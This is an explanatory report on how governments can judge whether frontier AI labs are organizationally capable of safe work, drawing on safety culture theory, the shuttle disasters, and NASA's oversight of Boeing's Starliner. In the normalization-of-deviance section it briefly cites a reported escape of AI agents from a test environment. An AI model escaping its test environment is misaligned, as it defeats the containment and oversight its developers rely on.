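# How governments can assess whether a frontier AI developer's organization is capable of safe work

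## What it means for an organization to be capable of safe work

A frontier AI developer (or "lab") is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. An organizational assessment is a structured judgment of how such a company makes and carries out decisions that affect safety, rather than a test of its product. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long assessed manufacturers and power plants this way, and NASA does the same for the companies that build its spacecraft. NASA distinguishes insight, which means watching a supplier's work, from oversight, which means checking and approving it. Governments that buy from or regulate AI labs have far less practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of labs still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

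### What a model test leaves open

Officials with a full set of test results for a lab's newest model know how one version of it behaved under test conditions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that rewording a test's prompts can shift scores significantly, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

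Better tests would help, but they would still assess only the model. Brundage and colleagues attribute risk to the way software, computing hardware and governance interact, and note that a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. An accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also emphasize interaction, drawing on the study of accidents, which can happen even when every component works to its specification. When Boeing added a subsystem to the 737 MAX, it offered regulators the subsystem's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety. The version on the MAX differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

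In a hypothetical case, a lab's model passes every test the agency sets. Three weeks after release, a product team that is behind schedule gives the model permission to run commands on customers' servers. The lab's rules require new tests after a change like that, but the team files it as a minor update, as it did with its last four changes, none of which caused trouble. Monitoring software flags some odd commands, and the alerts go to two engineers who also cover another product and close most alerts unread. One of them gets worried and tells a manager, who would rather not raise it in launch week. The vice president who could switch the feature off hears about the problem from a customer.

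Every result in the agency's file is still accurate, but the file does not record who may change the model, who reads the alerts, or who holds halt authority, meaning the recognized power of a named person or body to stop a training run, test or release.

Bad habits can endanger a lab even if it has many safeguards, because a single cause can weaken them all. If four safeguards each failed one time in ten, and independently, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. They would fail together more often if they shared a weakness. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that culture can create such shared weaknesses because it pervades the whole organization, so it can open gaps in many defenses at once.

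### Culture, system and climate

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on that year's reactor accident at Chernobyl. The operators had put the reactor into a state that virtually guaranteed an accident, but blaming them would have explained little. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's retrospective, nobody had ever stated several vital operating principles, so the operators had not violated them. Nobody had told the operating organization how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power, either.

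The phrase became common before people agreed on what it meant. The same group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. In other words, safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organization's daily work. The group held that sound procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It also expected every operator who read its description to reply, "But this is what we do already".

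A safety management system is the set of formal procedures by which a company finds, assesses and controls hazards, and checks that the controls work. It typically produces corrective actions, which are recorded changes meant to remove the cause of a problem, each with an owner, a deadline and a check that it worked. A company can have a complete system and a poor culture. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the safety management system of Boeing's airliner division in 2020. Four years later, in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, outside experts agreed that Boeing's procedures reflected the international and FAA frameworks. But they also found that the average employee did not understand their own role from the documents, and that many staff doubted the system would last.

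Safety climate is narrower than culture. It is what staff say about safety at work at a given moment, usually in a survey. NASA surveys each of its centers every three years, and in one round the agency scored high in most categories but lower on whether people "manage change well". That result shows what staff perceived, and finding out whether managers really do handle change badly, and why, requires looking at what they did.

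The three are easy to confuse, especially in documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 percent for having "a strong risk culture", based on a passage in the company's own framework about "embedding risk-aware practices" in daily work. The passage is good evidence of how the company wants to be seen. Edgar Schein, an organizational scholar quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for conflicts between an organization's professed values and its people's visible behavior, and then to find out what drives that behavior.

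### Reason's five components

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, dismissed the IAEA's definition of safety culture as "something of a 'motherhood' statement" because it gave an ideal but no means of reaching it. He sided with those who treat culture as something an organization has, in the form of practices, rather than something it is. Managers can change practices, though they can rarely change adults' values, and outsiders can observe practices, which is why his account has been so useful to assessors. His account has five components.

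In a reporting culture, people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. At a lab, a researcher who finds that she left a test model connected to the open internet overnight reports it that morning, even though nothing happened. Such reporting depends on a just culture, in which staff trust that honest reports will not hurt them and know what conduct is unacceptable. In James Reason's account, the researcher would keep her standing, but a colleague who deliberately switched off logging to finish sooner would face discipline.

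British Airways offers some evidence that more reporting and greater safety go together. The airline told its flight crews that, except in rare circumstances, it would not discipline people who reported incidents. Reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. James Reason took this as a sign of success, though he did not compare British Airways with an airline that made no such promise. Even so, the figures suggest that a rise in reports does not necessarily mean a rise in danger.

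In a flexible culture, control passes during an emergency from the usual hierarchy to the people on the spot who know the task, and returns to the hierarchy afterward. For example, if a training run starts to behave strangely overnight, the engineer on duty pauses it without waiting for a director's approval. In a learning culture, people are able to draw the right conclusions from incidents and willing to carry out major reforms. After a monitoring failure, a lab with such a culture hires more reviewers and delays a release instead of just adding a line to a checklist.

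Together, these four produce an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate the system have current knowledge of what determines its safety. For example, the executive who approves a model's release knows which tests the team cut short, how many alerts nobody has read, and who objected. Reason treated an informed culture as equivalent to a safety culture for most purposes.

Boeing adopted all five components by name, but when the FAA panel interviewed its staff, most lacked a working understanding even of "just culture" and "reporting culture", the two the company had concentrated on. Some could still describe things they did every day that fit those two components. An assessor who tests staff on vocabulary may therefore judge a company too harshly, or may overrate one that has trained its staff to recite the terms.

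### Normalization of deviance

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

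The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger disaster because she was looking for an organization that had broken its own rules. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the official report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives, she instead found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making structure. She called what went wrong normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet.

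The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not predicted a poor seal, so the first eroded O-ring violated the design. Engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA flew again. That decision set a precedent. Engineers then took further erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, and they accepted a wider range of damage after each safe return. The board compared the growing body of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband".

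Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this seemed reasonable to people inside NASA. After a flight with damage, the next would show little or none, so a fix seemed to have worked. Other incidents happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that people no longer saw it as a warning. Schedules and annual budgets also created what Vaughan calls a culture of production. NASA halted flights for unmistakable threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to be surviving. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so each review ratified the one before. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding anything.

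Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting strikes by insulating foam, and the investigation board found the same pattern. The board's finding is weaker confirmation than it first appears, because Vaughan worked on its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that draws the parallel.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI labs, citing, among other things, the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026. They argue that each model a lab releases without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, and that a lab can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. They chose their historical cases from famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show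 how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. An assessor can't use this theory to predict whether a lab will fail, but can usefully ask which exceptions the lab has granted itself and whether it judged each one against the original rule or against the previous exception.

### Competence, control and candor

Being capable of safe work requires at least competence, control and candor, and a company can have one without the others. Competence means having the necessary people, skills and resources. Control means having procedures that staff follow. Candor means that bad news reaches the people who make decisions.

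The Challenger disaster shows that an organization can follow its review procedure without being capable of safe work. Thiokol's engineers knew enough to object, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident confirmed that NASA followed its review procedure. But NASA had imposed a formal launch constraint because of O-ring damage, and the booster project manager had waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, and several inches of readiness paperwork did not mention the O-ring problem. Vaughan disputes part of this account. She argues that everyone at the agency knew about O-ring erosion and that the problem was how they had come to rate the risk. On either account, an inspector who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedure would have passed the agency.

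During Columbia's last flight, engineers took 40 minutes to brief one group of managers on the foam strike. When the subject later came before the team in charge of the mission, it was a three-minute item, and the official minutes of that meeting left it out altogether, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found.

The distinction matters because each quality calls for different evidence. Staffing figures help assess competence, and records help assess control. Boeing counted completed courses for its safety management training, but such a count does not show whether employees learned the material. Candor is the hardest to assess from documents, because a lab may have a speak-up channel (any route by which staff can report a safety concern, inside the company or to a regulator) that staff avoid. The FAA panel learned that at Boeing, managers who decided on pay and promotion might also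 investigate safety reports. A small lab of gifted researchers who argue freely but keep no record of who approved a release has nearly the opposite problem from Boeing, yet one overall score would make the two companies look alike.

### The case for judging outputs alone

Many engineers and officials would skip assessing the organization and judge a lab by what comes out of it, such as test results, incidents and harm. Reason himself conceded that, to people with a hard engineering background, attempts to describe organizational culture must seem to have "the definitional precision of a cloud". *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, says that no universal definition exists and lists candidates ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". An agency that denies a contract over something it cannot define risks acting arbitrarily.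 Companies can also prepare their employees for an assessment. Some of the Boeing employees the panel interviewed mentioned a briefing from the company's lawyers beforehand.

That advice is sound where failures are frequent and mild, because evidence accumulates quickly, but not where accidents are rare and severe. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident. If every flight had carried an independent 12 percent risk of loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 5 percent (0.88^24). So the record could not rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a risk of roughly 12 percent per flight. To show from its flight record that the risk was below one in a thousand, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss. A lab that releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, will never build up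 a record like that.

Reason argued that when there are no bad outcomes, an organization has to collect other data: incidents, near misses and regular checks on what he called the system's "vital signs". Such measures are leading indicators, meant to change before accidents happen. The number of overdue corrective actions is one example. Leading indicators also partly answer the complaint about vagueness. The IAEA group acknowledged that attitudes are intangible and proposed to test them through their tangible effects. Its questions include two whose answers an inspector can check: whether staff can name recent violations of the plant's operating limits and what has been done to prevent a repeat, and whether the backlog of temporary modifications is growing.

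This reply shows that outputs are not enough, but it doesn't show that assessments of culture work. Reason noted that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied 42-fold among the world's airlines, though they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, and he thought differences in safety culture likely explained most of the variation. He acknowledged that airlines also differ in money and in the countries they fly from, but he offered no measurement that would separate the effects of these factors from those of culture. Until tests show that a method of scoring culture predicts accidents, an agency can defend a finding based on a lab's unread alerts more easily than one based on its attitude.

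## How NASA judged SpaceX and Boeing in the commercial crew program

NASA's commercial crew program pays private companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. It is the fullest public example of a government buyer assessing its suppliers as organizations. SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, has carried one crew, in 2024, and NASA decided not to risk bringing them home in it. Before and after that flight, officials interviewed staff, investigated failures and audited the program. They learned a lot about Boeing, and some of their most serious findings were about NASA itself.

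### Buying rides instead of a spacecraft

After NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. Because of delays to the commercial program, it bought six extra seats for $490 million, according to a 2016 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

In 2014, NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. The companies own their vehicles and NASA buys transportation, according to NASA OIG's June 2026 audit summary, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. NASA wanted two different systems so that it could still fly if one was delayed or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

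Under a fixed price, the supplier absorbs most overruns. Starliner's extra costs had passed $2 billion by 2025, and Boeing bore most of them. This protects taxpayers, but it also means the company pays for every extra test it runs. NASA also did not hold firmly to the price. A 2019 audit criticized almost $300 million in payments to Boeing above the agreed amount, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA "Overpaid" Boeing*. NASA's Office of Inspector General questioned $187 million as unnecessary. NASA had meant that money to speed Boeing up.

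Buying a service also changed how NASA supervised the work. NASA owns much of the design of the Space Launch System, its Moon rocket, and supervises subcontractors more directly (SpaceQ, 2026). With the commercial capsules, it leaned toward insight over oversight, meaning it would watch the companies' work but approve less of it.

NASA OIG had warned about a loss of control in 2013, when NASA was still funding the capsules through Space Act Agreements. These were looser than ordinary contracts and limited NASA's ability to dictate specific design and safety requirements during development. The companies wrote their own requirements for passing two major design reviews, and NASA reviewed them and concurred. From early in its development, Starliner's propulsion system lacked the required backups for the engine firing that brings the capsule out of orbit. According to SpaceQ's summary of the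 later investigation, nobody identified this serious flaw until shortly before the 2024 crewed flight. NASA might have found it sooner if it had had more control over the early reviews, though that is hard to prove.

### The culture reviews of 2018

In November 2018, SpaceX and Boeing both planned to fly astronauts the following summer. The Washington Post reported that NASA would first review each company's safety culture. The review would start in 2019, take months and involve hundreds of interviews, according to SpacePolicyOnline's summary of the story, *Washington Post: NASA To Conduct Safety Review at SpaceX and Boeing*.

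Three unnamed sources told the Post that Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, had triggered the review. He had smoked marijuana and sipped whiskey during a livestreamed podcast more than two months earlier. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, confirmed the review but gave a broader reason, saying the public needed to know astronauts would be safe. Eric Berger, a space reporter at Ars Technica, wrote that NASA seemed to be "forced" into the review, and two of his sources described political pressure. He also pointed out that NASA's astronauts were then flying on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, one of which had recently arrived at the space station with a hole drilled in it, and that the rocket carrying the next one had failed in flight.

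Staff have good reason to be guarded in interviews if they believe a review is a punishment for their boss's behavior or a gesture for politicians. NASA could have reduced that risk by publishing its reasons for the review, and the questions it wanted to answer, before starting.

Howell (2019), in *After Musk's Pot Escapade, NASA Paid for SpaceX's Safety Review*, relayed a Politico report that NASA had paid SpaceX $5 million for the safety review and Boeing nothing. A NASA spokesman said it was standard practice to pay for work beyond the original contract. He said NASA had decided not to modify Boeing's contract after discussions with the company, but he did not explain why. The review's scope was also unclear. Howell wrote that it covered employee education and the drug rules for federal contractors, which have little to do with whether an engineer can stop a launch.

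SpaceX's review had taken place by July 2020, according to Burghardt's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*. But none of these accounts reports any findings from it, so readers can't tell from them whether NASA learned anything from the interviews that its engineers at SpaceX did not already know.

### The 2019 flight and the assessment of Boeing

Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on December 20, 2019. The capsule had set its clock from the rocket's about 11 hours before launch, when the rocket's clock was not yet correct, so it missed the engine firing due 31 minutes into the flight. By the time controllers had put it into a stable orbit, it no longer had enough fuel to reach the station. Engineers then searched the software for similar mistakes and, before the landing, corrected one that would have made the service module, which holds most of the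 thrusters, hit the capsule after the two separated.

According to NASA's early findings, quoted by AmericaSpace, both errors had got past several safeguards, although testing could have detected them. Boeing had not run an end-to-end test of the mission before the flight, and a joint NASA and Boeing team recommended running one before every future flight.

That team listed 61 corrective and preventive actions in March 2020, and by July NASA counted 80 recommendations. Only seven were changes to Starliner's software. Another 35 concerned processes and operations, such as putting more people in reviews and involving experts more in safety-critical areas, and 21 concerned testing and simulation. The list also included a change to Boeing's safety reporting structure. NASA withheld the full text as "company sensitive and proprietary", so outsiders could not check most of the recommendations.

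NASA also classified the flight as a "high visibility close call", meaning an event that hurt nobody but could have become a serious mishap. The classification led to a separate review of organizational factors at NASA and Boeing, according to Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner*. Investigators interviewed more than 20 people from the two organizations.

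In March 2020, NASA announced a third step, an Organizational Safety Assessment of Boeing's workplace culture, to take place before any crewed flight. Assessors would interview a cross-section of employees at several sites, including senior managers, middle managers, supervisors, engineers and technicians. Such a sample lets assessors compare what executives believe about the company with what technicians see.

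Accounts of what happened next conflict. In July 2020, AmericaSpace wrote that the assessment "was executed", while Burghardt wrote that NASA still planned it but had put it on hold because of COVID-19 and the large number of in-person interviews. Burghardt's account is more credible because it gives the assessment's status at the time and a reason for it. The AmericaSpace passage closely follows the wording of NASA's March announcement and seems to report a plan as a completed event.

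So NASA had probably not completed the assessment by July 2020, and it is unclear whether it did so later. The Space Review's *We failed them*, a long account of the investigation into the 2024 flight, mentions no findings from it, and neither does the Inspector General's 2026 summary. It is also unclear how this assessment related to the one ordered in 2018. In October 2019, NASA's spokesman called Boeing's review "underway", yet five months later NASA announced an assessment of Boeing's culture as a new step. Burghardt described the new assessment as similar to the review at SpaceX, which suggests that NASA may never have completed an equivalent review at Boeing.

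### Why NASA watched SpaceX more closely

Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, said in July 2020 that Boeing's software problems had gone unnoticed because NASA's oversight was insufficient. He said NASA may have assigned more people to SpaceX's software than to Boeing's because it was more comfortable with Boeing's familiar methods than with SpaceX's less traditional ones.

In 2026, NASA OIG found the same habit, and not only in software. It determined that the agency had initially been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long spaceflight experience and its use of components that had flown before. Boeing and the companies it had absorbed had worked on NASA's crewed missions since the beginning, and Boeing was the prime contractor for the space station, but other teams had earned much of that record on other vehicles. The record was therefore weak evidence about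 whether the Starliner team had tested its clock.

Closer supervision may not explain why SpaceX's capsule succeeded, because SpaceX had already been flying cargo to the station for NASA and the two companies differed in many other ways. The narrower lesson is that a buyer should send its reviewers where an error would do the most damage. NASA appears to have sent them where the methods looked strange instead. When a reporter asked about supervising SpaceX, Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, similarly said that the approach should depend on the safety of the mission, regardless of the contractor or its past success.

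In 2020, NASA responded to the software failures by placing its own staff with Boeing's software team. It also planned more software audits and a new review of every hazard report that relied on software as a safeguard. These changes were sensible, but Starliner's next serious failure was in its thrusters.

### The crewed flight of 2024

NASA had warnings about the thrusters too. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters then failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022. According to Isaacman, investigators often stopped before finding the direct cause, and either applied a fix or accepted the failure as an "unexplained anomaly".

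NASA then accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight without settling whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. The investigators concluded that this mischaracterized how serious the risk was. NASA's decision resembles how it came to treat damage to the shuttle's O-rings as acceptable, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance.

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on June 5, 2024, for a stay of one to two weeks. As they approached the station, five thrusters shut down and Starliner could no longer move forward. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, explains that the thrusters were physically intact, but the software stopped using them because pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside set limits. Heat had partly vaporized the propellant on its way to the thrusters, and swollen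 valve seals had restricted its flow. Controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and the crew docked.

Seven of the eight helium lines in the service module's propulsion system also leaked during the mission. After months of debate, NASA sent Starliner back empty in September 2024. During the descent another thruster failed, which left one working thruster for that axis of control. The investigators concluded that if that one had failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

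The first outside assessment came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a standing body that has reviewed NASA's safety since 1968. The panel commended NASA's handling of the mission in its next annual report, according to Tribou, in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. A year later, NASA's own investigators described that handling very differently. Both assessments could be partly right, since NASA made a cautious final decision through a process that many of the people involved found miserable.

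### What the investigators found

NASA chartered an independent Program Investigation Team in February 2025 to examine technical, organizational and cultural causes. The team finished in November, and NASA published its report on February 19, 2026, with redactions it had coordinated with Boeing. Most of the redacted text is in the technical chapters, according to The Space Review, so outsiders can examine the organizational findings more closely than the engineering.

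For those findings the team relied on 66 interviews, with people from senior managers to line engineers. It made 61 recommendations, a figure that Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) and Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026) both give. (The 61 actions from March 2020 are a different list, and the matching number is a coincidence.)

The team named three root causes, and none of them was a broken part:

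- NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the program, so it never gathered enough data and knowledge about the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
- Boeing's systems engineering during the design phase was inadequate, which left the thrusters operating outside the range for which the company had qualified them. Boeing also relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough.
- The commercial crew program had a culture that sought two successful providers, and this led it to accept more risk.

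The interviews illustrate the third cause. Isaacman said that witnesses routinely described a belief that the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Some staff felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Interviewees thought that strong personalities in the program and at Boeing presented data too optimistically, and some saw this as lobbying. One said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

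Schedules added to the pressure. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date. The investigators linked this to fatigue, lower trust and a restricted effort to reduce risk. A team that always expects to launch within six months has little reason to start a longer test program. Isaacman also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, 2026).

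While the astronauts waited in orbit, meetings about their return went badly. Technical teams lacked time to analyze their data. Managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that would decide how the crew came home. "There was yelling in meetings," one interviewee said, and another described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Scientific American reported that staff outside Boeing and the commercial crew program felt particularly excluded. The program, the separate office that runs the space station, and Boeing had overlapping roles, so it was unclear who had authority to decide.

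This evidence has limits. The team interviewed people after they knew how the flight had turned out, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. Some findings are explicitly about perceptions, such as that leaders seemed dismissive of dissent. The report itself described crew safety as the main subject of discussion throughout the mission. The account is more believable, though, because interviewees brought up the unprofessional conduct without being asked, and survey respondents also gave low ratings to team dynamics and organizational structure. The 41-month figure also comes from launch schedules rather than memory.

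Isaacman's own remarks need more caution than the investigators' findings, because he had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule as a private astronaut and put part of the blame on his predecessor, Bill Nelson. The investigators had finished their work the month before he took office.

### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General's June 2026 audit found that NASA had accepted unrealistic launch and test schedules from Boeing, and that this led to shortfalls in hardware, software, propulsion and simulator testing.

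The contract gave NASA limited rights to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training, but NASA did not use them. As a result, it did not fully analyze failures that had occurred in the simulators. This reflects worse on NASA than if the contract had given it no such rights, because it could have asked for the data.

NASA also took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. A mishap qualifies if it involves at least $2 million in damage, the loss of a crewed vehicle, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Isaacman said the cost had exceeded the damage threshold about a hundredfold. The category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also a recent belly landing by a NASA research plane that hurt nobody, so the classification alone does not mean Starliner's flight was as serious as the shuttle disasters.

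The delay had practical effects because a Type A mishap requires an independent investigation and an entry in NASA's mishap databases, where engineers on other programs can learn from it. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety advisory panel, argued that a prompt classification after docking would also have made it much clearer who decided what about the crew's return. The auditors blamed ambiguous rules for the delay. That may be too generous, since NASA managers who wanted Starliner to succeed had reason to prefer a milder label, but the published summaries do not show that anyone deliberately delayed the classification.

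*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists the auditors' six recommendations, all of which NASA accepted. NASA is to delay payments to Boeing until it has certified Starliner for crews, and to record and resolve every problem from the 2024 flight in its mishap system. It is also to get access to the companies' simulator testing of hardware and software changes, clarify its rules for classifying mishaps, agree a schedule with Boeing for the next flights, and hire people with critical skills. Hiring may be the hardest of these, since NASA cut its workforce by more than 20 percent in 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Inspector General warned that staff shortages could weaken oversight further.

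### What the reviews caught and what they missed

The 2020 reviews correctly identified weak software testing at Boeing and weak supervision by NASA while there was still time to fix both. Boeing flew again without a crew in 2022, so no astronaut depended on the first round of repairs. But the joint team's recommendations mostly concerned software, testing and communications, where the flight had visibly gone wrong. There was already evidence that the thrusters were overheating, yet Starliner carried a crew in 2024 without an adequate fix. The design also still lacked backups for leaving orbit.

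If NASA had carried out the assessment of Boeing's culture in 2020, it might have exposed some of the problems. Technicians and engineers at several sites could have told interviewers about gaps in testing, or about subcontractors whom nobody checked. But two of the three root causes were at NASA, and an assessment confined to Boeing's employees would have been unlikely to find them. The close-call review did cover both organizations, yet NASA continued to accept Boeing's schedules and explain away failed thrusters.

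Two of the three root causes of the failure were NASA's own, but that does not mean NASA bears two-thirds of the blame. Boeing designed a propulsion system that ran too hot and lacked required backups, and NASA's light supervision did not create those defects. NASA missed some of the problems, underrated others, and put two people on board anyway. "We accepted the vehicle. We launched the crew to space," Isaacman said, and he assigned NASA "a considerable portion" of the responsibility.

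SpaceX's record complicates the criticism of hands-off contracts. The company worked under the same kind of contract as Boeing and had completed 12 crewed missions by the June 2026 audit. Light supervision therefore did not make the program fail, but it may have made NASA slow to see which of its suppliers needed closer supervision, and the agency's assumptions about Boeing made that worse.

### Boeing's response and the case for two suppliers

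On the day NASA released the report, Boeing claimed "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes across the team" in line with the findings, but it gave no measure of the cultural changes. Boeing had responded to news of the first culture review in November 2018 by saying that its culture "ensures the integrity, safety and quality of our products". Thirteen months later, Starliner flew with its clock set wrong. The new claim may well be true, but NASA would need evidence to establish it, such as completed corrective actions, test results and fresh interviews.

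Boeing also said it remained committed to NASA's goal of having two providers. The 2024 flight is a good argument for that goal. NASA could refuse to bring the astronauts home on Starliner because it had another American spacecraft available. With only one supplier, NASA's managers would have faced a much harder choice. SpaceX also flew missions earlier than planned to cover for Boeing's delays, which cost NASA an extra $17 million.

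Yet NASA's wish for two suppliers also helped cause the danger. NASA admitted that it had let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission. Having a second supplier protects a buyer that is willing to ground either one for as long as necessary. But if the people who judge a supplier's safety also want to keep it in business, they have a motive to pass it. A government that wants several AI labs to compete for its contracts could face the same conflict, and it would do better to separate the officials who want more competitors from those who decide whether a lab is safe enough.

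NASA is still pursuing the goal. In September 2026 it announced upgrades to Starliner and new rocket certifications that will cost it another $359 million, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). Boeing plans an uncrewed flight in January 2027, with thermal barriers and other changes that lowered thruster temperatures by around 100°F in ground tests. Astronauts won't fly until about mid-2028, after a redesign of the thruster valves. This plan is more cautious than the one in 2024 and fits Isaacman's promise that no crew will fly until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes.

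The benefit to the space station will be small, because NASA plans to retire it in 2030 and Emily B estimates that the two companies will hand over to each other only three times before then. Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's operations in low Earth orbit, argues in Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) that Starliner also matters for the commercial stations that may follow. The Space Review doubted that enough demand would appear in time to make Starliner a viable business. But SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon by 2030, and its successor, Starship, is too big to dock with a station. NASA could then have to judge Boeing's safety with no other American capsule available.

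## Choosing the assessor and securing access

NASA had rights to Boeing's simulator data but did not use them. An agency that wants to assess an AI lab often has no such rights, so it needs a legal way to get access to the company. It also needs assessors, and independent ones are hard to find because many of the people who understand these companies have worked for them, have friends there, or depend on them for access.

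### The responsibility test in US procurement

Before a US agency awards a contract, its contracting officer must determine that the company is "responsible". Subpart 9.1 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, sets out the standards. They cover money, delivery, past performance and integrity, and also require the "necessary organization, experience, accounting and operational controls, and technical skills". The regulation gives quality assurance measures and safety programs as examples.

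US procurement law therefore already contains a test of the organization, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. The officer must find a company not responsible unless information clearly shows that it is. An officer who lacks information can request a pre-award survey, in which government specialists evaluate the company's ability to perform the contract, on site if necessary. They report on standard forms for technical capability, production, quality assurance, finances and accounting. Those categories suit a manufacturer, and none of them is about whether staff dare to report problems.

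The FAR also discourages these surveys for commercial products and services unless the circumstances justify the cost, and labs sell most of their models commercially. There is another gap when an agency gets a model through a cloud company, because the cloud company is then the contractor and normally judges its own subcontractors. The officer may still assess a subcontractor directly when that serves the government's interest.

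A less familiar but more promising provision lets the officer work with specialists to develop special standards of responsibility for a particular purchase or class of purchases. The solicitation must state these standards, and they must apply to every bidder. An agency buying AI for hospitals could require each bidder to name the person with halt authority and to produce records of the last times anyone used it. A refusal based on a standard announced in advance is also easier to defend in court than one based on a general complaint about culture.

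But the test ends when the agency signs. A lab that dissolves its safety team a month later has still passed. (The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, so an agency should check the wording in force before relying on any of these provisions.)

### Audit and data clauses

After awarding a contract, an agency has the rights the contract gives it. The standard audit clause for negotiated contracts mostly concerns costs and prices, but it also lets Congress's auditors at GAO examine records directly pertinent to the contract and interview current employees about transactions under it. The usual terms for commercial purchases omit the interviews. They let the agency inspect or test what the company delivers, which assesses the product rather than the organization.

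An agency that wants to see how a lab makes decisions therefore has to write its own contract clauses, and it has the most leverage before it signs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build auditing requirements into procurement and make them strongest for uses such as health and defense. A lab may refuse these terms if the agency is a minor customer or if few competitors could do the work.

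Some agreements fall outside most of the FAR. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement often used for prototypes. NASA's Space Act Agreements, which limited its control over the early design of the commercial capsules, are similar. The two sides can negotiate any access they like, possibly better than an ordinary contract provides, but an agency that forgets to ask for access has no standard clause to fall back on.

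Even a well-written contract usually covers only the work the agency is paying for. If a lab uses an unreleased model to run its own research, no customer has bought that model, so a customer's right to inspect its purchases does not cover the model.

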